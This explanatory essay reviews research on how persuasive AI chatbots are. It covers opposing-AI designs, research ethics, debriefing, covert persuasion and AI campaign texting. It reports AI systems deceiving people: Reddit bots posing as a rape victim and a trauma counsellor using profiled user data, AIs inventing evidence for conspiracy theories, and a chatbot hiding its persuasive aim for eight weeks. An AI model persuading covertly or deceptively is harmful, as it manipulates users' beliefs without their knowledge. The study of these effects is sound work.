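The net gain is 2.6 points, or between 1.4 and 3.8 points if we use the other two results for the fourth group. These estimates assume that the people who hear each side are no easier to persuade than the rest, which is doubtful when people choose their own chatbots and news.

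### Which argument wins?

A model of attitudes that Druckman describes helps to explain why opposing arguments may not cancel. It treats an attitude as a weighted average of a person's evaluations:

Attitude = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is the person's evaluation of one aspect of the issue, and each w is how much that aspect matters to them, with the weights adding up to 1. His example is a new housing development that would help the economy but harm the environment. If a resident rates it 80 out of 100 on the economy and 20 on the environment, and weights the two equally, her attitude is 50. A message about jobs might make her think only of the economy and raise her attitude to 80, while a message about wildlife might lower it to 20.

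The two effects, +30 and −30, don't necessarily cancel, because after hearing both messages she has to decide how much each aspect matters. If she gives the economy a weight of 0.8, perhaps because she trusts the person who brought it up, her attitude is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68. With a weight of 0.3, it is 38. Experiments that present one message at a time can't measure these weights.

In 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how adults and students respond to competing arguments about limits on urban growth and about whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. Some participants read an argument for one side and others read arguments for both, and the arguments differed in strength. Evenly matched arguments tended to offset each other. When one side had a stronger argument, that side usually won, and repeating a weak argument did little to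 help it. In the rally experiment, the argument that the event threatened public safety won when its source was credible and the source of the free speech argument was not.

Chong and Druckman's explanation is that hearing a dispute makes people put more effort into comparing the arguments. Competition would then make weak arguments less persuasive, but not necessarily strong ones.

Researchers usually identify strong arguments by asking people how strong they seem, which limits what we can learn from the finding that stronger arguments win. Druckman calls this a tautology, and these ratings also poorly predict which of two messages persuades more. AI researchers could avoid the problem by measuring how much each AI changes people's views on its own, then testing whether the more persuasive AI also wins when people hear both.

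Hearing the other side can even make a message more persuasive. In a 2018 experiment by Druckman and two colleagues, partisans who watched a news segment from media aligned with the other party moved away from its position. For example, Democrats who saw a Fox News segment supporting oil drilling became more opposed to drilling. But when people watched partisan media and then discussed the subject in a group that included supporters of the other party, they became relatively more favourable to that party's view. The researchers suggest that the give-and-take of conversation made people more reflective.

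Stanley and colleagues (2020), whose work Druckman also reviews, asked people for their positions on five little-discussed policies, such as fracking and a return to the gold standard. They then randomly assigned participants to read arguments for their position, arguments against it, or a mixture. Whichever they read, participants were more likely to keep their original position than to change it. The arguments could still have had a large persuasive effect, since most people would also keep their position if 30 in 100 changed sides.

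### When the arguments arrive at different times

Presenting both arguments at once is the simplest design, but outside a survey people usually hear them hours or weeks apart. Researchers can instead present the arguments one after the other and randomize the order. Suppose support for a policy averages 55 among people who hear the argument for it last, and 49 among people who hear that argument first. The average over both orders is 52, so each argument gains 3 points from being heard last. If every participant had heard the argument against the policy last, the researchers would have found 49 and mistaken the effect of order for an interaction between the arguments.

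A longer gap between the two conversations gives the effect of the first more time to fade. Suppose an AI raises average support from 50 to 60, and 4 of those 10 points remain a month later. An opposing AI then lowers support by 8 points, to 46. The second side appears to have won, although its AI was less persuasive and the two effects are still additive. If both conversations had taken place on the same day, support would have ended at 52.

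To measure the rebuttal's effect, researchers need a group that talks to the first AI and then has a neutral chat a month later. In this example that group would average 54, so the rebuttal lowered support by 8 points, the same amount as among people who never talked to the first AI. If the rebuttal had lowered support by only 3 points, the first conversation would have made people more resistant to it.

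In their 2010 experiments on timing, Chong and Druckman found that most people who received competing messages days or weeks apart gave more weight to the later one, mainly because the effect of the earlier one had faded. This tendency was strongest among people who don't like to think issues through. More deliberate thinkers tended to keep the opinion they had formed first.

An early message can also influence which arguments people look for afterwards. Druckman and colleagues (2012) gave some participants an argument for universal health care based on reducing inequality. These participants later chose to read articles that made the same kind of argument, and they rejected arguments about the cost when they saw them later. An experiment that assigned every message would have missed this, because participants could not have chosen what to read.

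The effect of a rebuttal also depends on how strongly people hold their first opinion. In a working paper on counter-framing (trying to undo an earlier message by presenting the issue differently), Chong and Druckman report that a counter-frame always worked on people whose initial opinions were weak, however much time had passed, and that repeating it could make it work better. But tactics that succeed with these people may be counterproductive with people who hold stronger views, so a rebuttal's average effect could hide opposite effects in the two groups. Researchers should therefore measure how certain people are after the first message, as well as which side they favour.

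Even in one-sided experiments, participants have already heard arguments about familiar issues, which researchers call pretreatment. In one study of politically engaged people, neither the economic case for a publicly funded casino nor the social case against it had any effect. According to Druckman, the participants had heard the economic argument before and had already formed strong opinions in favour. A chatbot's arguments about abortion therefore compete with years of earlier messages, even if the study presents no others. On an obscure issue, the chatbot's arguments may be the first that people hear, and the effect measured in the experiment could shrink much more than on a familiar issue once opponents respond.

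### One participant and two opposing AIs

A second conversation with an opposing AI is harder to design than a second text, because participants can bring up what they heard in the first conversation. Someone who has just heard that a minimum wage increase would eliminate jobs may repeat that claim to the second chatbot, which can then respond to it. A fixed text can respond only to claims that were anticipated when it was written.

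Researchers also have to decide whether to give the second AI the transcript of the first conversation. The transcript lets it rebut particular claims, as an opponent in a debate would. Withholding the transcript is closer to what happens when someone opens a different chatbot, which makes its own side's case without knowing what the first one said. Randomly assigning the transcript would show how much direct rebuttal adds. Because the AI that speaks first has no transcript, each side needs to go first for some participants.

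A third option puts both AIs in the same chat. Each can reply to the other immediately, but the participant may say less and mostly watch. Researchers can instead ask a single chatbot to present both sides, but that chatbot controls how much space each side gets and has no reason to make either case as well as an advocate would.

The main results on AI persuasion provide little evidence about any of these settings, because the experiments with debaters and canvassers, with the 707 issue stances, and with the campaign videos all measured opinions after people had heard from one persuader. They don't show how much of an AI's effect would remain after a conversation with an equally capable opponent, whether the more persuasive of two models would still be more persuasive if they competed directly, or how long people would remember either side.

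If AI persuades mainly by supplying facts that people have never heard, an opposing AI could supply just as many, and the two effects might largely cancel out. But an AI with many true facts on its side may gain from competition if people compare the arguments more carefully. It is also unclear how well a human could counter an AI. In the experiment with canvassers, AI's effect was 5.9 pp larger, so if the effects added, people who heard an AI argue for a policy and a canvasser argue against it would end up 5.9 pp more favourable. This assumes that canvassers are as persuasive against a policy as for it, and that arguments work equally well on someone who has just read a dozen AI messages.

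### When another AI is listening too

Opposition can also come from another listener who isn't convinced. Sasaki and Inaba tested this in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) with 480 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. An AI running on GPT-4.1 encouraged participants to eat regular or balanced meals. In three of the four conditions, a second AI called Yuu joined the chat, and the first AI tried to persuade it too.

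Yuu began by raising doubts. In two conditions it gave in at the third of five turns, and in another it remained doubtful to the end. Some participants had a friendly five-turn chat with Yuu beforehand about exercise, sleep or cleaning. The table shows how much attitudes changed, in points on a five-point scale, relative to a control group that talked only to the persuader. The first two figures are calculated from the paper's reported differences between conditions.

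| Yuu's behaviour | Friendly chat first | Change relative to the persuader alone |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded at turn three | Yes | +0.27, not significant |
| Persuaded at turn three | No | −0.16, not significant |
| Never persuaded | Yes | −0.36, significant |

The clearest difference is between the first and last rows. Both groups had the friendly chat, but attitudes changed by 0.63 points more when Yuu gave in than when it did not. The paper attributes this to conformity, people's tendency to go along with others. But the result doesn't show that adding a persuaded companion makes an AI more persuasive than it is alone, because neither group differed significantly from the control group.

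The evidence that a sceptical companion weakens persuasion is also incomplete. The group with the sceptical Yuu had a friendly chat and the control group did not, so the effects of the chat and the scepticism can't be separated without a group that had a sceptical Yuu and no chat. Every group had a persuader, so the experiment can't show whether the persuader still had any effect when Yuu remained sceptical. The raw changes in attitude can't show this either, because people reported how often they ate three meals a day in the first survey and how often they would like to in the second.

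Sasaki and Inaba also asked participants to reread each of their messages and rate how far they had accepted the persuasion when they wrote it. Acceptance jumped at turn three in the groups where Yuu gave in, but not in the group where it held out. This fits the conformity explanation, but demand effects may have contributed. Before the chat, participants had practised judging from an agent's replies whether it had accepted the persuasion, so they knew what the researchers were interested in.

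Several AIs arguing the same side are not necessarily more persuasive than one. Sasaki and Inaba cite a 2009 study in which adding persuaders made participants feel more alienated and reduced persuasion. Other studies they cite found that watching one agent persuade another can influence people more than being addressed directly.

A sceptical listener differs from an opposing persuader, although both may raise the same objections. Yuu asked questions and voiced doubts, so participants could have responded to its reasons or just to its continued doubt. To tell these apart, researchers could randomly assign people to a companion that expresses doubt without giving reasons, one that gives reasons, or a second AI that uses the same reasons to argue openly for the other side.

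## What do consent, deception rules and debriefing leave unmeasured?

Almost everyone in the experiments described so far knew they were taking part in research. Ethics committees review studies on people before they start and normally require informed consent, meaning that participants learn roughly what the study involves and agree to it. Researchers who mislead participants usually have to explain the deception afterwards in a debriefing and undo any harm if they can.

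Rules on consent, deception and debriefing protect participants, but they also change what a study measures. Someone who has just read a consent form may treat a chatbot's claims more warily than someone who comes across the same claims on a forum. A successful debriefing removes the effect that a follow-up survey would have measured.

Researchers can still conceal some things from people who have consented to a study. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, and Lin and colleagues described a partisan AI as neutral. In both cases, though, participants had agreed to be in a study.

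### The Reddit experiment

Without asking for consent, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted from dozens of accounts from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Willison in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. To make the comments more effective, another AI searched users' posting histories for clues to their age, race, gender, location and politics, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers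 checked each comment before it went online.

The forum's moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025. One information scientist called it among the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The research director of a Cornell University lab argued that it had damaged the forum, because members could no longer trust that they were talking to people. The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated members and had not asked first, although the forum had helped with other studies.

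The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rule. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, they also claimed that no comment advocated a harmful position. But The Decoder gives an example of a bot arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

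The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to follow the forum's rules, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. But the university told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong, and the company prepared legal demands. The researchers then chose not to publish. The university told Research Live that they did so "of their own accord", and the ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly.

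A draft had already circulated. It put the AI comments at three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit*. Persuasiveness was measured by how often comments earned a "delta", which users award to a comment that has changed their view.

The results would have been hard to interpret even in a peer-reviewed version. Deltas are public acknowledgements from people who had asked for counterarguments, and they don't measure how much an opinion changed. The AI also had personal information about users and could invent relevant life experiences. Participants didn't know they were being studied, but the experiment also deceived them about who wrote the comments, so the ratio can't show how persuasive honest AI comments would be to unsuspecting readers.

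### How a warning changes the effect

Researchers can measure the effect of awareness without secrecy by randomizing what they tell participants. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, some participants read, just before their conversation, a warning that people can prompt LLMs to persuade or manipulate and that the models may present information selectively.

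| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4.1 | Grok 4.5 |
| Subject | Housing policy | One of 15 political questions |
| Participants | 1,992 | 1,216 |
| Effect of the general warning, in points on a 0 to 100 scale (95% interval) | −1.8 (−2.9 to −0.7) | −3.2 (−6.5 to 0.0) |
| Effect of a warning that also revealed which side the AI would argue | Not tested | −3.5 (−6.9 to −0.1) |

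Combining the two experiments, the researchers estimate that warnings cut attitude change by 48% (37% to 60%). That percentage is less certain than the interval suggests, because the combined reduction was 2.1 points and unwarned participants moved 8.4 points on average, which would make the reduction only 25%. The two averages probably weight the experiments differently.

Some of the unwarned participants' movement is also regression to the mean, because the AI usually argued against their first answer. If regression accounted for 2 points of an 8-point change, a warning that removed 4 points would have halved the measured change but cut persuasion by two-thirds, from 6 points to 2.

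If an ethics committee required such a warning in every study, the studies would therefore measure how much people are persuaded after being put on their guard. The warning could also change which persuader appears to be better. Suppose an AI moves people 14 points and human persuaders move them 8. If a warning about AI halves only the AI's effect, the humans will appear more persuasive, by 8 points to 7.

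Asking participants how much they trust AI might not reveal the problem, because the warnings had no significant effect on general trust in generative AI (−0.8 points, interval −2.4 to 0.7).

### AI that argues for conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) exposed consenting participants to false claims. In four experiments, 3,996 US adults named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. The consent form warned them that information in the study might be inaccurate, and they knew they were talking to an AI.

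People who had heard the case for the theory then went through a two-stage debriefing. First they read that the AI may have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. Then they talked to a new AI, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut every false claim. They rated their belief before the first conversation, after it, and after the correction.

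| Change in belief on a 0 to 100 scale | Study 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | Study 2: standard GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| After the AI argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| From that point to the end of the correction | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| From the start to the end of the correction | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| After the AI argued against the theory (other participants) | −12.1 | −12.9 |

The first three rows don't add up exactly, probably because only the first adjusts for starting belief. There was no neutral group, so these are before-and-after changes. But people were randomly assigned which side to hear, and hearing different sides moved the two groups in Study 1 about 26 points further apart.

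In both studies, the researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence. In Study 3, they told it to use only accurate arguments, and the increase in belief fell to 4.6 points, partly because the AI did not argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations. If an ethics committee had required truthful persuasion from the start, this would have been the only result, and it would have greatly understated what a dishonest campaign could achieve.

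### Does debriefing work?

On average, the correction more than reversed the increase in belief, but corrected participants still ended up 6 to 10 points more convinced of the theory than people who had only heard the case against it. One possible reason is that the second AI was told to rebut false claims, but only about a quarter of the claims in Study 1 were clearly false. The second AI may not have answered true claims that the first AI had arranged misleadingly.

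An average can also hide people for whom the debriefing failed. The published test statistic for Study 1 implies that individual changes from the first rating to the last had an SD of about 21 points. If those changes followed a bell curve, about 39% of participants believed the theory more at the end than at the start. Random rating error would explain some of these cases, but researchers should report this share along with the average.

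Participants had also just confirmed that the AI had probably misled them, so they knew which answer the researchers expected. The last rating covered only the theory they had discussed. The AI's arguments for a theory had increased participants' trust in AI by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale and, in an exploratory analysis, their belief in other conspiracy theories. The researchers didn't test whether the correction reversed either change.

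*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of AI writing assistants in *Science Advances* in which a simpler debriefing failed. In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing. Some received autocomplete suggestions that favoured standardized testing, and their attitudes were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote without help. The suggestions also had more influence than a list of the same arguments.

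The second experiment had 1,097 participants and four topics, including fracking and the death penalty. The researchers measured opinions weeks beforehand, which made it harder for participants to connect the two surveys. Before they started writing, some participants read a warning that the suggestions were biased. Others learned this immediately after writing. Neither message reduced the shift in attitudes.

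The experiment was probably large enough to detect a major benefit. If participants were split evenly among control, unwarned, warned and debriefed groups, and answers had an SD of 1 point, the difference between any two groups would be uncertain by about ±0.17 points. Halving a half-point shift would reduce it by 0.25 points, which exceeds that margin, but a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

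The results may differ from those of the literacy experiments because the task is different. A warned person can look for flaws in a chatbot's argument, but someone who writes an essay with biased suggestions produces the argument themselves. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, or find those arguments easier to recall. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

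The debriefings also differed. Telling people that an AI was biased gives them no reason to reject any particular argument, whereas the debriefing in the conspiracy study rebutted specific claims. Such rebuttals are difficult to use for the death penalty, because much of the disagreement is about values. Researchers could test which part of a debriefing works by randomly assigning people to rate their belief either after the written disclosure or after the corrective conversation.

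### Outcomes that are off limits

Because participants are corrected immediately, researchers cannot observe how long belief in a conspiracy theory would have lasted. The long follow-ups of AI persuasion concern policies, candidates and attempts to *reduce* conspiracy beliefs, so it is unknown whether harmful false beliefs fade at the same rate.

Costello and colleagues judged it unethical to get people to publish posts promoting conspiracy theories, so participants in Study 4 wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share them. When the AI argued against a theory, the share of participants who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points.

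When Claude Opus 4.6 argued for a theory, that proportion rose by only 8.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, although belief rose by 23.2 points on the 0 to 100 scale. Grok 4 produced a similar pattern. The researchers conclude that truth has an advantage in what people share, even if not in what they believe. They argue that demand effects can't explain this because they would be equally strong on both sides.

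Social desirability could still explain part of the result. Admitting to a researcher that you would spread a conspiracy theory is more embarrassing than saying you would argue against one. People might behave differently on an anonymous account, and researchers could find that out only by observing real posts.

### Transcripts that outsiders can't read

Ethics and security rules also limit what other researchers can check. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld nearly all the transcripts of the 18,978 conversations in their experiments with debaters and canvassers because the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that supported the work, does not allow them to be shared with third parties. Besides privacy, the concern is that transcripts labelled with their persuasive effects could be used as training data.

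The team published measures computed from the transcripts, such as the number of claims, but not the transcripts themselves. Other researchers can repeat the analysis linking claims to persuasion, but they can't check whether the software counted the claims correctly or look for other explanations, such as flattery or better replies to objections.

Open data can expose mistakes. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that problems with the public dataset from the 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs made some published values hard to reproduce. After learning of these problems, the researchers found that they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently. *Science* issued an expression of concern while it evaluated the corrected results, which the researchers say match the originals in direction, significance and approximate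 size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students have reproduced the findings in two experiments of their own.

The security argument has some merit, but withholding the transcripts won't stop a well-funded organization. At about £2.80 per conversation, it could collect a similar number of conversations for roughly £50,000 in participant payments. Independent researchers who want to replicate the work face the same cost. Costello and colleagues, by contrast, put the conversations from their first study online to browse, even though in them an AI without safeguards promotes conspiracy theories.

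A compromise would be to let approved researchers analyse the transcripts on a secure computer without copying them. They could count the claims again and test other explanations, and the training data would stay private. This would require a change to the institute's policy.

### Delayed debriefing, general consent and harmless topics

Researchers could postpone the debriefing until after a follow-up survey. In the meantime, participants might act on a false belief or pass it on, and some would never return. If a study lost 31% of its participants, as the one with debaters and canvassers did over several months, that 31% would miss a correction given only at the follow-up. The researchers could email it to them but wouldn't know who had read it. Delaying the debriefing would be hard to defend if the false claim were about vaccines.

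Delaying a correction is easier to justify when the false claim is harmless. For example, an AI could argue that the newer of two medieval bridges is the older one, and the researchers could correct this a month later. People care little about such questions, so the size of the effect would be a poor guide to how well an AI can promote conspiracy theories. But if the effects of arguments for true and false answers faded at the same rate, follow-ups on ordinary policy issues would be a somewhat better guide to how long harmful persuasion lasts.

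Researchers could also keep the immediate correction and ask about the belief again two months later. This would show whether the correction holds, but not how long the belief would last without it.

General consent is more useful for studying people who are off their guard. Panel members could agree that an AI might try to change their opinion without warning at some point in the next two months. Researchers could then remind a random half just before the persuasive conversation. The difference between the halves would show how much the reminder weakened persuasion. However, people willing to sign up may be unusually trusting, and those without a reminder might still be suspicious.

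On a forum such as r/changemyview, researchers could ask the moderators for permission and reply only to members who had opted in. Other people would still read the comments without having consented. A label on the discussion would inform these readers, but it would also warn the participants.

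## Do survey effects predict persuasion in ordinary life?

People outside a study can ignore the message, which paid participants rarely do. Political scientists have long compared laboratory and survey experiments with field experiments to find out how much this matters for human persuasion.

### Human persuasion in the laboratory and at the door

In 2013, Jennifer Jerit, Jason Barabas and Scott Clifford reported a laboratory experiment and a field experiment on media effects that they had run at the same time. Effects were generally larger in the laboratory, where participants had the news in front of them, than in the field, where they could leave a newspaper unread at home.

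Alexander Coppock and Donald Green reviewed pairs of laboratory and field experiments in 2015 and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between their results. Treatments with larger effects in the laboratory tended to have larger effects in the field. But as with the comparisons of MTurk and national samples, a high correlation doesn't show that the effects were the same size. Coppock and Green also warned that researchers had chosen the pairs ad hoc and that selective publication could distort the correlation. If their result carries over to AI, survey experiments are a better guide to which of two chatbots is more persuasive than to how many votes either would win.

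Effects in real campaigns can be very small. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 existing field experiments on US campaigns with nine of their own. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. They found effects in two rare situations. In one, a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. In the other, campaigns contacted voters long before election day and measured the effect immediately, but that effect faded. Most AI persuasion experiments resemble the second situation, since they measure opinions minutes after the message.

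Long conversations about prejudice and policy have done better. In 2016, Broockman and Kalla reported that ten-minute doorstep conversations in South Florida reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months, compared with conversations about recycling. The researchers wrote to 68,378 registered voters, but only 1,825 completed the first survey and 501 came to the door.

In a later experiment by Kalla and Broockman, canvassers who only gave arguments had no effect on attitudes to unauthorized immigrants. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters without judging them, attitudes improved by about 0.08 SD for at least four months. AI seems to persuade survey participants mainly with facts. Since arguments alone didn't work for canvassers, there is reason to doubt that AI would be as persuasive on someone's doorstep or phone.

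### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups for eight weeks of chatbot use. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

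| Treatment | Effect on attitudes | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 SD | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 percentage points |

One open conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks with the covert chatbot. Random assignment made the groups similar, so differences between their participants can't explain this gap. The participants also weren't unusually hard to persuade, since the open conversation's 21-point effect is slightly larger than the effects Chen and colleagues found when they tested frontier models in surveys.

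The covert effect is small and could be zero. If the three groups were equally large and opinions eight weeks apart correlated at 0.7, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.10 SD, or somewhat wider with dropout. Even the upper end is about a quarter of the open conversation's effect.

How to interpret the covert effect depends on how often the policy came up. The estimate is an average over everyone who received the covert chatbot, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. If the chatbot influenced only people who did, its effect on them is 0.034 SD divided by their share of the group:

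| Share of people who discussed the policy | Effect on those people |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 SD |
| 50% | 0.07 SD |
| 25% | 0.14 SD |
| 10% | 0.34 SD |

In the first row, everyone heard the arguments but hardly anyone changed their minds. In the last row, the chatbot was about as persuasive as the open conversation, but nine in ten people never brought up the topic. A chatbot that waits for people to bring up the topic has the same small average effect in both cases, but one that raised it unprompted could be far more influential in the second.

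Among people who mentioned the policy, researchers can distinguish these cases by comparing those who used the covert chatbot with those who used the unmodified one. A person's first mention comes before any covert argument about the policy, so selecting people this way should not cause post-treatment bias.

### Why did the open conversation do so much more?

The covert and open treatments differed in several ways besides secrecy. The open conversation was entirely about the policy, while the covert chatbot had to fit its arguments into conversations about other things. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade than the effect of a covert argument made in week two. Hackenburg and colleagues found in experiments across 707 issue stances that roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month. At that rate, an effect of 0.36 SD would fall to 0.14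 SD.

Secrecy can also weaken persuasion by limiting what a chatbot can write. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot's effect relative to neutral descriptions of the books fell from 34.4 to 13.9 percentage points when it had to hide its intent. Differences in strategy and wording statistically accounted for 90% of the gap between the two versions, which suggests that the covert chatbot had to give up tactics that worked.

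If secrecy reduced political persuasion by the same proportion and 40% of the remainder survived, the effect would fall from 0.36 to about 0.06 SD, which is within the margin of error of Kalla's covert estimate. The calculation is rough because choosing an e-book differs from changing a political opinion, and the covert chatbot may have had several chances to persuade. But it shows that survey effects could be accurate for open conversations even if the covert effect is very small.

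Knowing what the AI was trying to do is a less likely explanation for why people were easier to persuade. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, belief fell by 9.1 points on average when participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This reduction was an estimated 1.8 points smaller than in the standard version, with an interval from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion, and the warnings in the AI literacy experiments also reduced it. If anything, then, the covert chatbot should have been more persuasive because people were not on their guard.

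Demand effects may also have widened the gap, because after eight weeks of covert hints participants may not know which answer the chatbot was meant to promote.

People's assumptions about a chatbot matter too, and these may differ between a study and ordinary life. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that measuring attitudes before and after a conversation is not enough to understand these assumptions. They analysed transcripts from the 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs and found that some participants dismissed the AI as naive, for instance because they thought it believed whatever it read. Someone might trust a chatbot they use every day more than one in a study, and trust a political campaign's chatbot less. Survey effects could therefore underestimate how persuasive the everyday chatbot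 is and overestimate the effect of the campaign's.

### Campaigns that text first

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. Campaigns can still invite people into such conversations. In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns texted voters and used AI to answer anyone who replied.

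According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns give speeches, press releases and other material to the vendor, and the AI draws on these instead of the open web. Vector Political, a Democratic consulting firm, has a second AI check each answer before it goes out. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, describes its AI as trained in "deep canvassing", a doorstep method that relies on long, sympathetic conversations.

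Most recipients never reply. The table includes an advertisement that Chen and colleagues ran on Meta's platforms, offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot.

| Who made contact | Contacts | Conversations or replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Political | Over 3 million texts | Over 35,000 | About 1.2% |
| Defend Our Courts, in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race | Over 1.1 million voters | Over 10,000 | About 0.9% |
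| Ace Parsi, a congressional candidate in West Virginia | 23,000 texts | About 400 | 1.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, with a $1 reward | 8,253 people who saw the advertisement | 102 | 1.2% |

The Wisconsin figures come from Wisconsin Public Radio. Deseret News (2026) reports that the conversations took place in under three weeks, so a campaign can reach thousands of people quickly even at these rates.

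The rates are only roughly comparable, because some count texts and others count people, and one person may receive several texts. OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) reports a higher response rate of 5% to 10%, with 10% to 20% of those who respond exchanging ten or more texts. This implies that between 0.5% and 2% of the people contacted have exchanges of that length. The higher response rate could include people who reply only to opt out.

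Santalucia also told CBS News that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. An hour of occasional texting may contain less argument than 14 minutes in a survey, and a long conversation doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

The conversations could help a campaign even if they persuade nobody. Convos, another vendor, scores each person from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign), so the campaign knows whom to contact again. Parsi's team planned to follow up with phone calls by human volunteers. Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact worked only in rare situations, one of which involved identifying persuadable voters, so better targeting could matter. An experiment that measures only the chatbot's effect on opinion would miss this benefit.

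### From one conversation to an electorate

The total effect of a campaign is a product of four quantities:

Net supporters gained = people reached × share who engage × effect on those who engage × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a campaign texts a million voters a month before an election. At Vector's rate, 12,000 of them have a conversation. If each conversation raises the chance of supporting the candidate by 10 percentage points and 40% of that effect lasts until election day, the campaign gains 480 supporters. The table compares this with two other ways to reach a million people:

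| Method | Share who engage | Effect on those people | Share that lasts | Supporters gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot by text message | 1.2% | 10 percentage points | 40% | 480 |
| Video advertisement | 100% | 0.05 percentage points | 100% | 500 |
| Covert chatbot | 100% | 1 percentage point | 100% | 10,000 |

The advertisement's effect is Chen and colleagues' estimate, which already allows for inattention and fading. The last row uses Kalla's covert estimate, which already includes people who never raised the policy. That row also assumes that the chatbot keeps arguing until election day.

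In this example, the "little effect" in Kalla's title produces about 20 times as many supporters as the text messages. Even if the text conversations had his full 21-point effect and none of it faded, they would gain 2,520 supporters. A tiny average effect matters more when it applies to everyone who uses a popular chatbot. According to Chen and colleagues, the leading chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025.

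The 10,000 shouldn't be taken literally, because the covert effect may be zero, it concerns a policy instead of a candidate, and a change of opinion need not change a vote. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the election experiments, makes a similar point about voting intentions in Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Someone would also have to control a widely used chatbot and avoid discovery for weeks, which an ordinary campaign can't do but a chatbot's developer might.

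The formula also fails if researchers take the effect from one group and the engagement rate from another. People who reply to a campaign's text may already support the candidate, which leaves fewer of them to win over. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those who came from the Meta advertisements.

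The example also assumes that texts have no effect on people who don't reply. If one in 5,000 of them were annoyed enough by the text to turn against the candidate, the campaign would lose about 200 supporters, or two-fifths of its gain. Experiments that begin once a conversation has started can't detect this loss.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that exposure usually determines the total effect. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but even very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average. In the example, each text conversation has 80 times the lasting effect of an advertisement, but only one recipient in 83 has a conversation, so the total effects are nearly equal. This 80-fold difference is unusually large by the essay's standard and depends on a very pessimistic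 assumption about advertisements.

### What does a persuaded voter cost?

That assumption comes from a cost comparison by Chen and colleagues (2025). In their survey experiment, both the human video and the chatbot raised support for in-state tuition by about 5 percentage points a month later. To estimate how much of the video's effect would remain outside a survey, the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners about YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%.

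Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, which reduces 5 points to 0.05 points. At $50 per thousand views, one persuaded voter costs:

$0.05 / 0.0005 = $100

For the chatbot, they measured the cost of starting a conversation and assumed that all of the 5-point effect would survive:

| How they recruited people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 |
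| Meta advertisement with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because Chen and colleagues assumed that it would keep 100 times as much of its survey effect as the video. If both keep the same share, the result reverses:

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video advertisement | Chatbot through a Meta advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $7,360 |
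| 14% | $7 | $526 |
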